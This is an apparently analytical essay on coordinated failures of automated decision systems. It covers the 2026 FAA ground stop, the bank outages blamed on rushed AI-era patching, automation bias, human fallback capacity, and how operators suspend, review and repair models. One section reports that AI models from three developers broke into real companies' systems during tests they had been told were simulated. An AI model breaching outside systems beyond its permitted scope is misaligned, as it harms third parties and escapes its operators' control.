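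Suspicion fell on SMART, an $875 million AI system that the FAA had unveiled in September and was introducing across the country. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) describes how a team near Washington uses it to analyse flight schedules, weather forecasts and hundreds of other data streams. The team sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them on to controllers to consider. A month before the ground stop, House Democrats had asked for an audit of the software because they worried that it might invent safety-critical information and that frontline staff had received little training.

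Officials ruled SMART out within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that it had no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to follow aircraft, and that there was "no possible way" it could have been responsible. Air Space Intelligence, which designed SMART, also denied any link. The officials and the company had an interest in the answer, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the same evening that the investigation was still going on. Even so, Duffy gave a good reason, because investigators could check whether the systems were connected. Bad advice from SMART might have led people to route flights poorly, but it is hard to see how it could have made radar signals drop out.

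The official explanation of what had gone wrong changed within a day. On Friday night, officials blamed overloaded, ageing equipment, and Duffy said that recently installed digital equipment had kept working. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that by Saturday Duffy was pointing to a contractor's work at a remote site, where L3Harris was updating old technology.

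The fullest account came on 1 December. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress about a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. Technicians tried and failed to install it on 21 October. On 13 November, a technician forced the installation through even though a flaw in the fibre-optic line was causing trouble. The router set off a flood of messages across the network, which disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. Friday's explanation that old equipment was overloaded was correct, but it did not identify the new router as the trigger.

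The companies involved still disagree about who was at fault. Ryan (2026), in *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, reports that L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the suspected device, says it worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary feature switched on. However, all of these accounts place the fault in the communications network, and none implicates SMART. An operator could reasonably rule out SMART as a cause even though the precise fault is still unresolved.

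The evidence against the router is also better than the evidence against SMART. SMART was new, but large organisations have many new things, and a rollout over several weeks would coincide with almost any incident in that period. The router began flooding the network soon after technicians turned it on. It had a mechanism that could cause the symptoms, and a second router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned.

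#### The bank outages

Microsoft's email service failed the day before the ground stop, and services at several banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) failed in the following days. United Airlines briefly held its departures. To many people this looked like one event. Mullin said that investigators had found no sign of AI interference in the ground stop, but three days later suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages.

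In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) collected the organisations' own explanations, which had little in common. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, while Microsoft blamed a months-old bug, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, had received nearly 6 million US reports in seven days, the most in a year. Yet it had recorded only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a usual five. A few failures at very prominent organisations can therefore look like a widespread crisis even when there are fewer major outages than usual.

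A possible link emerged on 18 November. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun, bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that AI models were finding security flaws much faster than before, and that hurried patches for those flaws had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the story. On the same day, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches were linked to the bank and NSA outages. On 24 November, Brian Moynihan, the CEO of Bank of America, one of the affected banks, publicly attributed recent glitches to real-time security patching in response to AI, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

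The patch explanation therefore became stronger within a week, and the amount of patching makes it plausible. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with patching. But Moynihan's explanation is a chief executive's account rather than a technical finding, and he can speak with authority only about his own bank. The bug at Chase may or may not have come from a patch.

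Administration officials said that the outages were not connected. This contradicts the patch explanation less than it seems to. Two banks with entirely separate software can both break it in the same week because both are rushing to patch it by the same deadline, and that deadline wouldn't appear on any diagram of their systems.

There is no evidence that AI models made wrong decisions in either the ground stop or the bank outages. An operator that had suspended its AI models in response to the headlines would have given its staff more work without fixing the actual fault. Because service would have recovered soon afterwards anyway, the operator could also have wrongly concluded that the suspension had worked.

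### Similar incidents at three developers

In the summer of 2026, AI models from three developers entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic described four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, most fully in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises they had been told were simulated, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. CNN reported a case at Meta in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported on Google's Gemini in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

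The resemblance doesn't establish a shared cause, and these models weren't making decisions about loans or patients. But people outside the companies learned of the incidents one developer at a time, so anyone who saw only the first announcement could easily have taken it for one company's mistake. Developers who run similar tests would have had reason to check them sooner if they had known about all three.

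### What the public record leaves out

These case reports don't show how often coordinated failures happen, because nobody knows how many groups of models have run without trouble, or for how long. Incidents get recorded when, for example, flights stop, nurses complain or investors lose money. Failures that inconvenience nobody powerful, or that the victims can't recognise as failures, mostly go unrecorded, so the published cases probably make detection look faster than it is.

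As of early December 2026, the public record appears to contain no confirmed silent failure that affected several independently built models in live, high-stakes use. The closest cases each meet only some of these conditions. Equifax's credit score errors were silent and affected real loans, but they came from one company's server. The hospitals all used the same sepsis model, and its accuracy is unknown. The services in the 2023 audit came from competing companies, but the errors were on test data. The quantitative funds had separate models and real money at stake, but their losses were obvious.

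The lack of well-documented cases is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Confirming one would require several firms' decisions on comparable cases, along with the right answers. Firms seldom share their decisions or know the right answers. Models share errors often enough in laboratory tests that it would be surprising if none had affected real decisions. But nobody has yet documented a case well enough to say how large it was or how long it lasted.

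| Case | What was shared | Who noticed, and how soon | How far anyone confirmed the cause | What people did meanwhile | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts, 2020 | One model, and the arrival of COVID-19 | Nurses at Michigan, within about four weeks | A later study confirmed the surge in alerts but didn't measure accuracy | Michigan paused the alerts | Researchers urged health systems to prepare for quick shutdowns |
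| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Similar positions, linked through market prices | The funds, as they lost money | Researchers inferred it from simulations and trading records | Funds cut their positions, which deepened the losses | Managers knew more about crowding, but selling continued |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | One network in front of several AI services | Automated tests, within minutes | Engineers traced the fault to one file | Engineers first suspected an attack, then restored an earlier file | Cloudflare promised stricter checks and more off switches |
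| Audit of commercial services, data from 2020–2022 | Unknown | Outside researchers, in 2023 | They confirmed the shared errors on test data, but not the cause | No response on record | Unknown |
| FAA ground stop, 2026 | One communications network | Controllers, the same day | The FAA traced it to a router installation, but the companies dispute who was at fault | The FAA held departures, with exceptions | L3Harris added safeguards and asked for a software change |
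| US bank outages, 2026 | Possibly the pressure to patch quickly | Customers, the same day | A senator's office and one bank's chief executive blamed patches | Bank of America assured customers that their money was safe | Lawmakers turned their attention to the speed of AI bug-hunting |

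## What studies show about people taking over

When a lender suspends its models, its staff have to do the models' work, and there are rarely enough staff. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day and each takes six minutes to review. It would need 125 underwriters working eight hours a day. If it has 25 trained underwriters, which is plenty when they review only the files on which the models disagree, they can decide 2,000 applications a day. After five days without the models, 40,000 people would be waiting, and the lender couldn't train new underwriters fast enough to help them.

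UK air traffic control faced an even worse shortage on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces it to one flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points on the route, one in North Dakota and one in France, had the same three-letter code. The software that prepares flight plans for controllers therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut down. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 the software handled at busy times. The failure affected more than 700,000 people.

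NATS, the company that runs the system, calculated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to do 80% of the software's work by hand. It also argued that so much typing would cause an unsafe number of errors. The review panel agreed that the extra staff were not justified on safety or cost grounds. The cost argument is debatable, because the panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, enough to pay for the extra staff for seven to nine years. The argument about errors is stronger, and it applies to any operator that plans to replace fast software with large numbers of people.

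### Choosing which cases people decide

An operator with too few people can give them the cases where delay or a mistake would do the most harm and postpone those that can wait. It can decide the rest with a simple published rule or an earlier model. Or it can stop taking cases, if that is safe.

Lending leaves the most room for delay. Many mortgage applicants lose little by waiting a few days, so underwriters can start with people who need money at once. For small loans, the lender might accept anyone who has missed no payments in two years and whose repayments would be less than a tenth of their documented income. This rule would turn away some good applicants, but staff can check it by hand and no provider can change it overnight. An earlier model makes finer distinctions than this rule, but it may have the same flaw as the current model, just as the backup at NATS had the same flaw as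 the main system.

An emergency department can't postpone triage, because triage determines who can wait. If the models that flag urgent patients fail, nurses have to assess everyone who arrives, using a short published scale, and less urgent treatment has to wait.

Air traffic controllers can safely stop service only to aircraft on the ground. During a failure in 2023, NATS and the European network manager limited departures, first to 360 flights an hour across UK airspace, then to 60 and finally to 30. Staff could type in only a limited amount of data, so they mainly updated the details of flights already in the air. The panel knew of no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure.

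There may be no point at which payments can be stopped safely. According to the Bank of England, members of the UK finance consortium worried in February 2026 that a kill switch, which turns a system off immediately, could hold up payments across the financial system. A bank might do better to let small, routine payments through under fixed limits and hold only large or unusual ones for staff.

Stopping can also make things worse when the operator hasn't planned where to stop. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some taxis stood still at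 intersections. The 829 taxis in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, though not all because of dark lights. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was much smaller, and that they worked in smaller outages. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so most of them handled the outage. But the power cut triggered requests for help from many taxis at once, much as a fault in one of the lender's models would flood its underwriters with disagreements.

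### Wrong advice and the people who check it

The cheapest fallback is to leave the models on and have staff approve every answer. Its main weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician had been right and the AI system was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, and in 2 of 25 if they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the more plausible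 ones.

Other studies seem to find much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. They corrected 477 mistakes and adopted a harmful wrong answer only 12 times (0.2%). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a 7% rate of automation bias among experts estimating the share of tumour cells in a sample, with 38 correct judgements overturned in 560 assessments.

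These rates are low partly because they are shares of all assessments, including those in which the AI gave no wrong advice. They are a fair guide to ordinary operation, when the models are mostly right. In a coordinated failure, wrong advice is common, so the share of wrong advice that people accept is more relevant. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept 31 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. If they had kept the same proportion while the AI was wrong on every question, their accuracy would have fallen from 71% to about 46%. They would probably have become suspicious well before that, but people have less reason for suspicion when an AI system is wrong about only one kind of case.

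Time pressure may make the mistakes worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure didn't change how often experts accepted wrong advice, but when they accepted it, their estimates were further from the truth. Underwriters with 8,000 files waiting would be under similar pressure.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers consult the same AI assistant, because their judgements aren't independent. Suppose two physicians would each have been right alone, but each has a 65% chance (15 in 23) of accepting a wrong answer from the assistant that seems well supported. If those chances were independent, both would accept the same wrong answer about 43% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because some wrong answers persuade nearly everyone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate,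 and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect.

During a suspected failure, staff should therefore decide cases without seeing the models' output. This takes longer and also hides good advice, which helped the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study far more often than bad advice hurt them. It makes sense for the cases under suspicion but would be wasteful as a routine practice.

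### Whether people lose the skill

People who have relied on models for years may be worse at deciding without them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI for other colonoscopies, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in season or in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

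A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After it was removed, their rate was 36.3%, which was not clearly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

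Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish result is the better guide for an operator, whose staff will have been using the models until the suspension. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, since its margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six found in the Polish study.

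Learning with AI doesn't necessarily prevent people from acquiring the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than conventionally trained ones, though the study had only six doctors.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

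Underwriters may be at similar risk because they see only the files on which the models disagree. They may get out of practice with ordinary files, and they may never have had to spot a wrong income figure that all three models accepted. Giving them a permanent share of ordinary files would keep them in practice, but this has to begin long before a failure.

### What happens when hospitals lose their systems

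Hospitals provide the best records of staff working without their usual software. In most of these cases, the staff lost electronic health records rather than AI models, but they also had to take over a fast system's work at short notice.

The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 affected many hospitals at once. Tully, Rao and colleagues tested hospitals' internet connections from outside and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). They identified 1,098 affected services, including 239 that dealt directly with patient care, such as viewing scans or monitoring unborn babies. Most of the outages they could time ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days. They couldn't tell from these tests whether staff found ways around the problem or whether patients were harmed.

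In 2017, a planned update went wrong and left three emergency departments in Sweden without electronic health records for 96 hours in total. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) uses a staff survey that was already under way. During the failure, the share of staff reports describing a high workload rose from 28.5% to 38.4% at the regional trauma centre and from 22.9% to 41% at a small rural hospital.

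The change in patients' length of stay varied by hospital. The rural hospital tracked its patients on a whiteboard, and the median stay hardly changed. The trauma centre used a simple digital list and brought in an extra team, and stays lengthened by 19 minutes. The third hospital had no substitute for tracking patients, and stays lengthened by 76 minutes, from 3 hours 34 minutes to 4 hours 50 minutes. Its staff were too busy to fill in the survey. The hospitals also differed in size and staffing, so the whiteboard may not be why the rural hospital did better, but it is a very cheap precaution.

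Working by hand also causes errors and delays. After a critical care unit in London lost its system and switched to paper, pharmacists found 26 medication errors in the charts of 47 patients, according to an abstract in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019). *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which surgical patients exposed to an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

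Sending cases elsewhere also has limits. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* examined hospitals near one that had been attacked. Admitted patients' median stay in the neighbouring emergency departments rose from 614 to 822 minutes. Together, the departments had to turn ambulances away for a median of 47 hours a day, up from 27. These neighbours still had working systems, but if several lenders use models with the same flaw, they will all need their underwriters in the same week and can't pass applicants to one another.

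### When suspension does less harm

Whether people are a safer choice than the models depends on how badly the models are failing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so on that test it could have become a good deal worse and still matched them. *AI Consilium* reports that a 2026 trial also found no automatic advantage for doctors with AI over AI alone. However, written cases leave out much of what doctors do, including examining the patient.

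An operator should suspend its models when their errors are expected to do more harm than human errors and delay combined. To compare these harms, a lender needs a common unit. For example, it could count a wrong decision as 100 points of harm and a day's wait as 10.

The reading model has again started recording weekly wages as monthly ones, so the lender wrongly refuses 700 of its 1,000 weekly-paid applicants each day. It also gets 200 of the other 9,000 applications wrong, as on a normal day. Underwriters working from original documents get 2% of files wrong.

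| Choice on the first day | Wrong decisions | People left waiting | Harm in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all models running | 900 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Suspend all models | 40 | 8,000 | 84,000 |
| Suspend models for weekly-paid applicants only | 220 | 0 | 22,000 |

Partial suspension is easily the best option. The underwriters can decide all 1,000 weekly-paid applications and still have time for the roughly 770 others on which the models disagree (at an error correlation of 0.4). At first, full suspension is only slightly better than doing nothing, and by the second day, when 16,000 people are waiting, it is much worse. If tired underwriters were wrong on 10% of files instead of 2%, full suspension would be worse than doing nothing from the start.

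The lender also needs to be less sure of a fault to justify partial suspension than full suspension. If the alarm is false, partial suspension does 22,000 points of harm, the same as leaving the models on, so the lender loses little by partially suspending them on a weak suspicion, except some of its underwriters' time. Full suspension on the first day is worth it only if the probability of a real fault is above about 91%.

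All of this depends on knowing which applicants the fault affects, so the lender needs to identify them quickly. The points also reflect a judgement about how much a refused loan or a lost day matters to people, so the lender should set them before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to defend a decision already made. During an incident, it can estimate the models' error rate from a small random sample and check whether that estimate changes the ranking of the choices.

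### Who may stop the models, and how

Someone needs the authority to act on that estimate. At NATS, managers made decisions jointly, and the review found that no single person was accountable for handling the incident. The engineer who could restart the system on site was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Staff followed the escalation procedure, so they waited more than three hours to call in a design expert and more than four to call in the manufacturer. The manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* recommends that hospital laboratories make one person explicitly responsible for deciding whether to continue.

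The lender could let the manager on duty suspend the models for one group of applicants without asking anyone, since a mistake would do little harm. A mistaken full suspension would do far more damage, so only a senior manager, or a named deputy on nights and holidays, should be able to order one. A second person should approve any restart, because the manager who ordered the suspension may be under pressure to end it.

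Software can alert people to a failure or take the first action itself. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after its taxis' requests for help surged. It has since added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a blackout area so that its taxis request help less often. An automatic stop should be as narrow as the evidence allows. At NATS, one flight plan caused the software to stop processing all the others. NATS defended this design, saying the software couldn't determine whether the fault was confined to one plan, and the shutdown did keep false data from reaching controllers.

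People can take over more easily if the operator has some finished work in reserve. UK controllers had four hours of processed flight data when the software stopped, although NATS thought that staff could keep it up to date by hand for only about two hours. For the lender, the equivalent is the time its applicants can wait. They may be able to wait out an outage of a few hours, but some outages last much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced onto manual procedures by a cyberattack stay on them for more than 24 days on average.

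Written procedures are of little use if nobody has practised them. AMC PSO, a US patient-safety organisation, published consensus guidelines for hospital record outages in *EHR Downtime* (2017). Yet in 46% of 76 reports of safety problems during such outages, staff had no procedure or didn't follow it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*. The Swedish staff had used their backup routines just before the unexpected breakdown, and Wretborn and colleagues suspect an unprepared hospital would have done worse.

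None of this evidence establishes how often an operator should rehearse, but planned maintenance is an easy opportunity. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that tried a small emergency ordering system during 90 minutes of maintenance at night. Staff placed 22 orders, which took about 19 minutes each on average to complete. A test at 2 a.m. is weak evidence of how a fallback would work on a busy afternoon, so the lender should also run its fallback for a few hours on an ordinary working day, with the underwriters who would be available in a real failure.

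### When the models are faster than people

A serious objection to all these arrangements is that automated systems can make decisions faster than any human can check them. In February 2026, members of the UK consortium discussed how AI agents may shorten decision times so much that escalation procedures and kill switches are too slow. A trading system could do its damage before anyone had read the alert. A lender that spread its 10,000 decisions evenly over 24 hours would make about 380 in the 55 minutes that Waymo took to suspend its service.

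Limits on automated action therefore have to take effect before people intervene. The lender normally refuses about 300 of its 1,000 weekly-paid applicants a day. Suppose its software stops issuing refusals to this group after the 400th in a day and holds the rest for an underwriter. Chance alone would almost never trigger this limit, since 400 is nearly seven standard deviations above normal. With the misread payslips, the limit would stop the software after about 280 wrong refusals instead of 700, even if no manager was available and nobody yet knew the cause.

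Delaying a decision is safe only where the delay does less harm than a mistake would. If an emergency department's models suddenly classed far more patients than usual as non-urgent, its software would have to treat those patients as urgent until a nurse had seen them, rather than hold them in a queue. The department would need enough nurses to see them.

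## What is known about reviewing decisions and repairing models

After underwriters take over the affected cases, the lender still has to find the people its models have already misjudged and make the models fit to use again. Repairs can destroy records needed for the review. If an engineer rolls back the reading model without saving the faulty version, the lender may never find out which payslips that version misread.

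The lender should therefore start by saving everything that shaped the decisions: each model's exact version, the prompts (written instructions) that staff gave the language models, the documents and figures the models received, their answers, and the credit bureau's records as they stood on the day. The bureau may later correct its records, and reviewers with only a new copy would then be unable to see why a decision went wrong. Staff also need to turn off any automatic deletion.

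Saving the code and training data without the trained model may not be enough to reproduce that model exactly. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how researchers built a new model for Scotland's health service in a secure environment but couldn't take the trained model out because it might leak patient data. They had to train it again elsewhere. The input data matched perfectly, but differences in computers and software kept them from reproducing the training exactly.

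It is harder to say how long to keep the records. US rules in 2024 required makers of medical devices to keep theirs for the device's expected life and at least two years after release, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Two years would be too short for some failures. In Michigan, people wrongly accused of benefit fraud were still waiting for compensation more than eight years after the failure ended.

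### Setting the failure window

The failure window usually starts before the first alarm, because a monitor can react only after some bad decisions have been made. With the misread payslips, the update arrived on Monday and the model failed the known-answer cases on Wednesday, about 20,000 decisions later.

Monitors that depend on outcomes are slower. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, studied models that predicted whether hospital patients with COVID-19 would be alive after 28 days. The monitor could not score a prediction until those 28 days had passed, and it evaluated predictions in batches of 2,000 patients, so any alarm would have concerned patients admitted at least 28 days earlier.

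To find the start of the window, the lender should work back to the last date on which it has evidence that the models were sound. It may find this date in a change log and can confirm it by replaying stored applications. If there is no obvious date, the lender can re-examine a sample of decisions from the middle of the possible period, then from the middle of whichever half contains the start, and so on. If the fault began once and persisted, six rounds narrow 64 days to one. A gradual fault has no exact start, so the lender has to set a limit for errors and use the date when they exceeded it.

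The window ends with the last affected decision, which may come well after the repair. For example, if the false incomes stay in customers' files, a later credit card decision could still use them.

### How many decisions to reopen

Suppose the window for a fault covers six days and 60,000 decisions. Underwriters re-examine a random sample of 400 and find 24 wrong. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% range (1.96 standard errors each way) is about 3.7% to 8.3%. If each decision concerned a different person, that range corresponds to about 2,200 to 5,000 people misjudged, including some who would have been misjudged without the fault.

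One underwriter can review the sample in a week, at six minutes a file. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many files. But even a very precise estimate would not identify most of the victims, since the lender has found 24 of roughly 3,600.

Reviewing a sample of cases is enough if the lender only needs to know whether the failure was serious or how much money to set aside, or if it can give everyone the same remedy, such as refunding a fee to all 60,000 applicants. The lender has to reopen every case when a wrong decision does serious harm and there is no other way to tell which applicants the failure affected. That would take all 25 underwriters 30 working days, leaving them no time for new applications.

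The lender can often use the sample to find most of the errors with less work. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants were paid weekly, and they account for 20 of the 24 errors. Half of the weekly-paid decisions were wrong, compared with about 1% of the rest. Reopening all 6,000 weekly-paid cases would take the underwriters three days and find about 3,000 of the 3,600 people. The lender should first test this pattern on a second random sample, because a search through 24 errors will turn up some patterns by chance. It should also tell the other applicants about the fault and let them ask for a review.

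### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefits fraud. WKAR (2017) reports that many lost wages or tax refunds to penalties. The state later carried out one of the best-documented look-back reviews of automated decisions.

Michigan's estimates of the error rate depended heavily on which cases it had reviewed. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases, or 93%. The state then turned to about 28,000 more cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the state was reversing only 47.5% of them. The finished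 review covered 62,784 unappealed cases, and the state reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. Applying the first batch's rate to all the cases would have overestimated the number of wrong accusations by more than 14,000.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the other 22,589, which it had passed to an investigator. The gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, since the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Even so, a 44% reversal rate is very poor for a process that included a human check.

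Reviewers also had to decide what counted as an error. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. If reviewers had checked only whether the state had overpaid these people, they would have upheld most of these accusations.

Michigan said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and it dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In January 2024, a court approved a separate $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

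Michigan's failure involved one system. If three models had agreed on each accusation, the findings would have looked better supported, and officials might have taken even longer to doubt them. A review of several models' decisions also has to record which models were wrong in each case, because the repair depends on it.

### Choosing a repair

If a false data feed caused the failure, the lender should correct the feed and keep the models unchanged. Otherwise it has five main options.

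| Repair | What changes | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The earlier version returns | A bad update | The earlier version may have the same flaw |
| Recalibration | The probabilities, but not the ranking of cases | Overall risk has risen or fallen | It can't correct a wrong ranking |
| Changed threshold | The cut-off between yes and no | Overall risk has changed, or the operator wants to be more cautious for a while | Fewer errors of one kind usually mean more of the other |
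| Retraining | The patterns the model has learned | The link between inputs and outcomes has changed | It needs reliable new outcomes and full retesting |
| Replacement | The whole model | The flaw is too deep to train away | It is slow, and the new model may share the flaw |

Recalibrating a model and changing the decision threshold can produce the same decisions. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%, and in a recession every group of borrowers defaults twice as often as predicted. The lender would refuse the same people whether it doubled all the predictions or lowered the threshold to 5%. Recalibration is better if the lender also uses the predictions to set interest rates. Neither would help with the misread payslips, because that fault ranks one group of applicants wrongly relative to the others.

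COVID-19 gave researchers a natural test of these repairs. Levy and colleagues used records of 34,912 patients to follow three kinds of model, all trained on patients from early in the pandemic. Of those early patients, 77% survived for 28 days, compared with 89% of later patients. The models still ranked later patients by their chance of survival about as well as before, but their predicted survival rates were off by an average of 11 to 12 percentage points. A change in the world caused this coordinated failure, but the researchers ran the models only on past records, so no patient's care depended on them.

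Recalibration, which adjusts only two numbers, cut the first model's average error from 11.9 points to 1.6. Re-estimating the model cut it to 1.4, which is hardly better. Rolling back to an older model would have been useless, since it would have been built with even less information about the disease.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) compared recalibration, complete refitting and a method that blends old estimates with new data. In simulations where death rates changed, all three worked better than leaving the model unchanged. But on real records from British general practices, none was best throughout, and in the last period the original model estimated the overall level of risk most accurately.

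One reason to be cautious about refitting a model is that some changes don't last. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found that the mix of surgical patients at one institution changed abruptly in the first wave and had almost returned to normal after the second. A model refitted to data from the first wave would soon have been out of date. Another reason is that some changes do little harm. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predicted risks of delirium and sepsis drifted at some hospitals without making the models less useful for decisions.

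Retraining on a fixed schedule may be worse than retraining when there is evidence of a problem. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated both approaches with data from seven Toronto hospitals and got better predictions when detected shifts triggered the updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a six-year study by Davis and colleagues of a kidney-injury model. Monitoring led them to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice, and its predicted risks were more accurate than those of a model retrained every year.

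It is less clear how much history a retrained model should learn from. Subasri and colleagues got their best results with the latest 60 days of data. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. The studies used different models and methods, so a lender would have to test both approaches on shifts in its own past data.

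Replacing a system can take years. Michigan officials awarded a $78 million contract for a successor to MiDAS and expected the work to take two years, Bridge Michigan reports.

### When the operator rents the model

Our imaginary lender built its scoring model but rents the other two. It can't retrain a rented model, and it can roll one back only if the provider still offers the old version. The FDA's guidance illustrates how much users depend on the maker. In it, the FDA asks makers whether users can opt out of an update, whether results will show which version produced them, whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version, and whether the maker will rerun past patients' data on the new version. A hospital can do little about these after a failure if its contract doesn't mention them.

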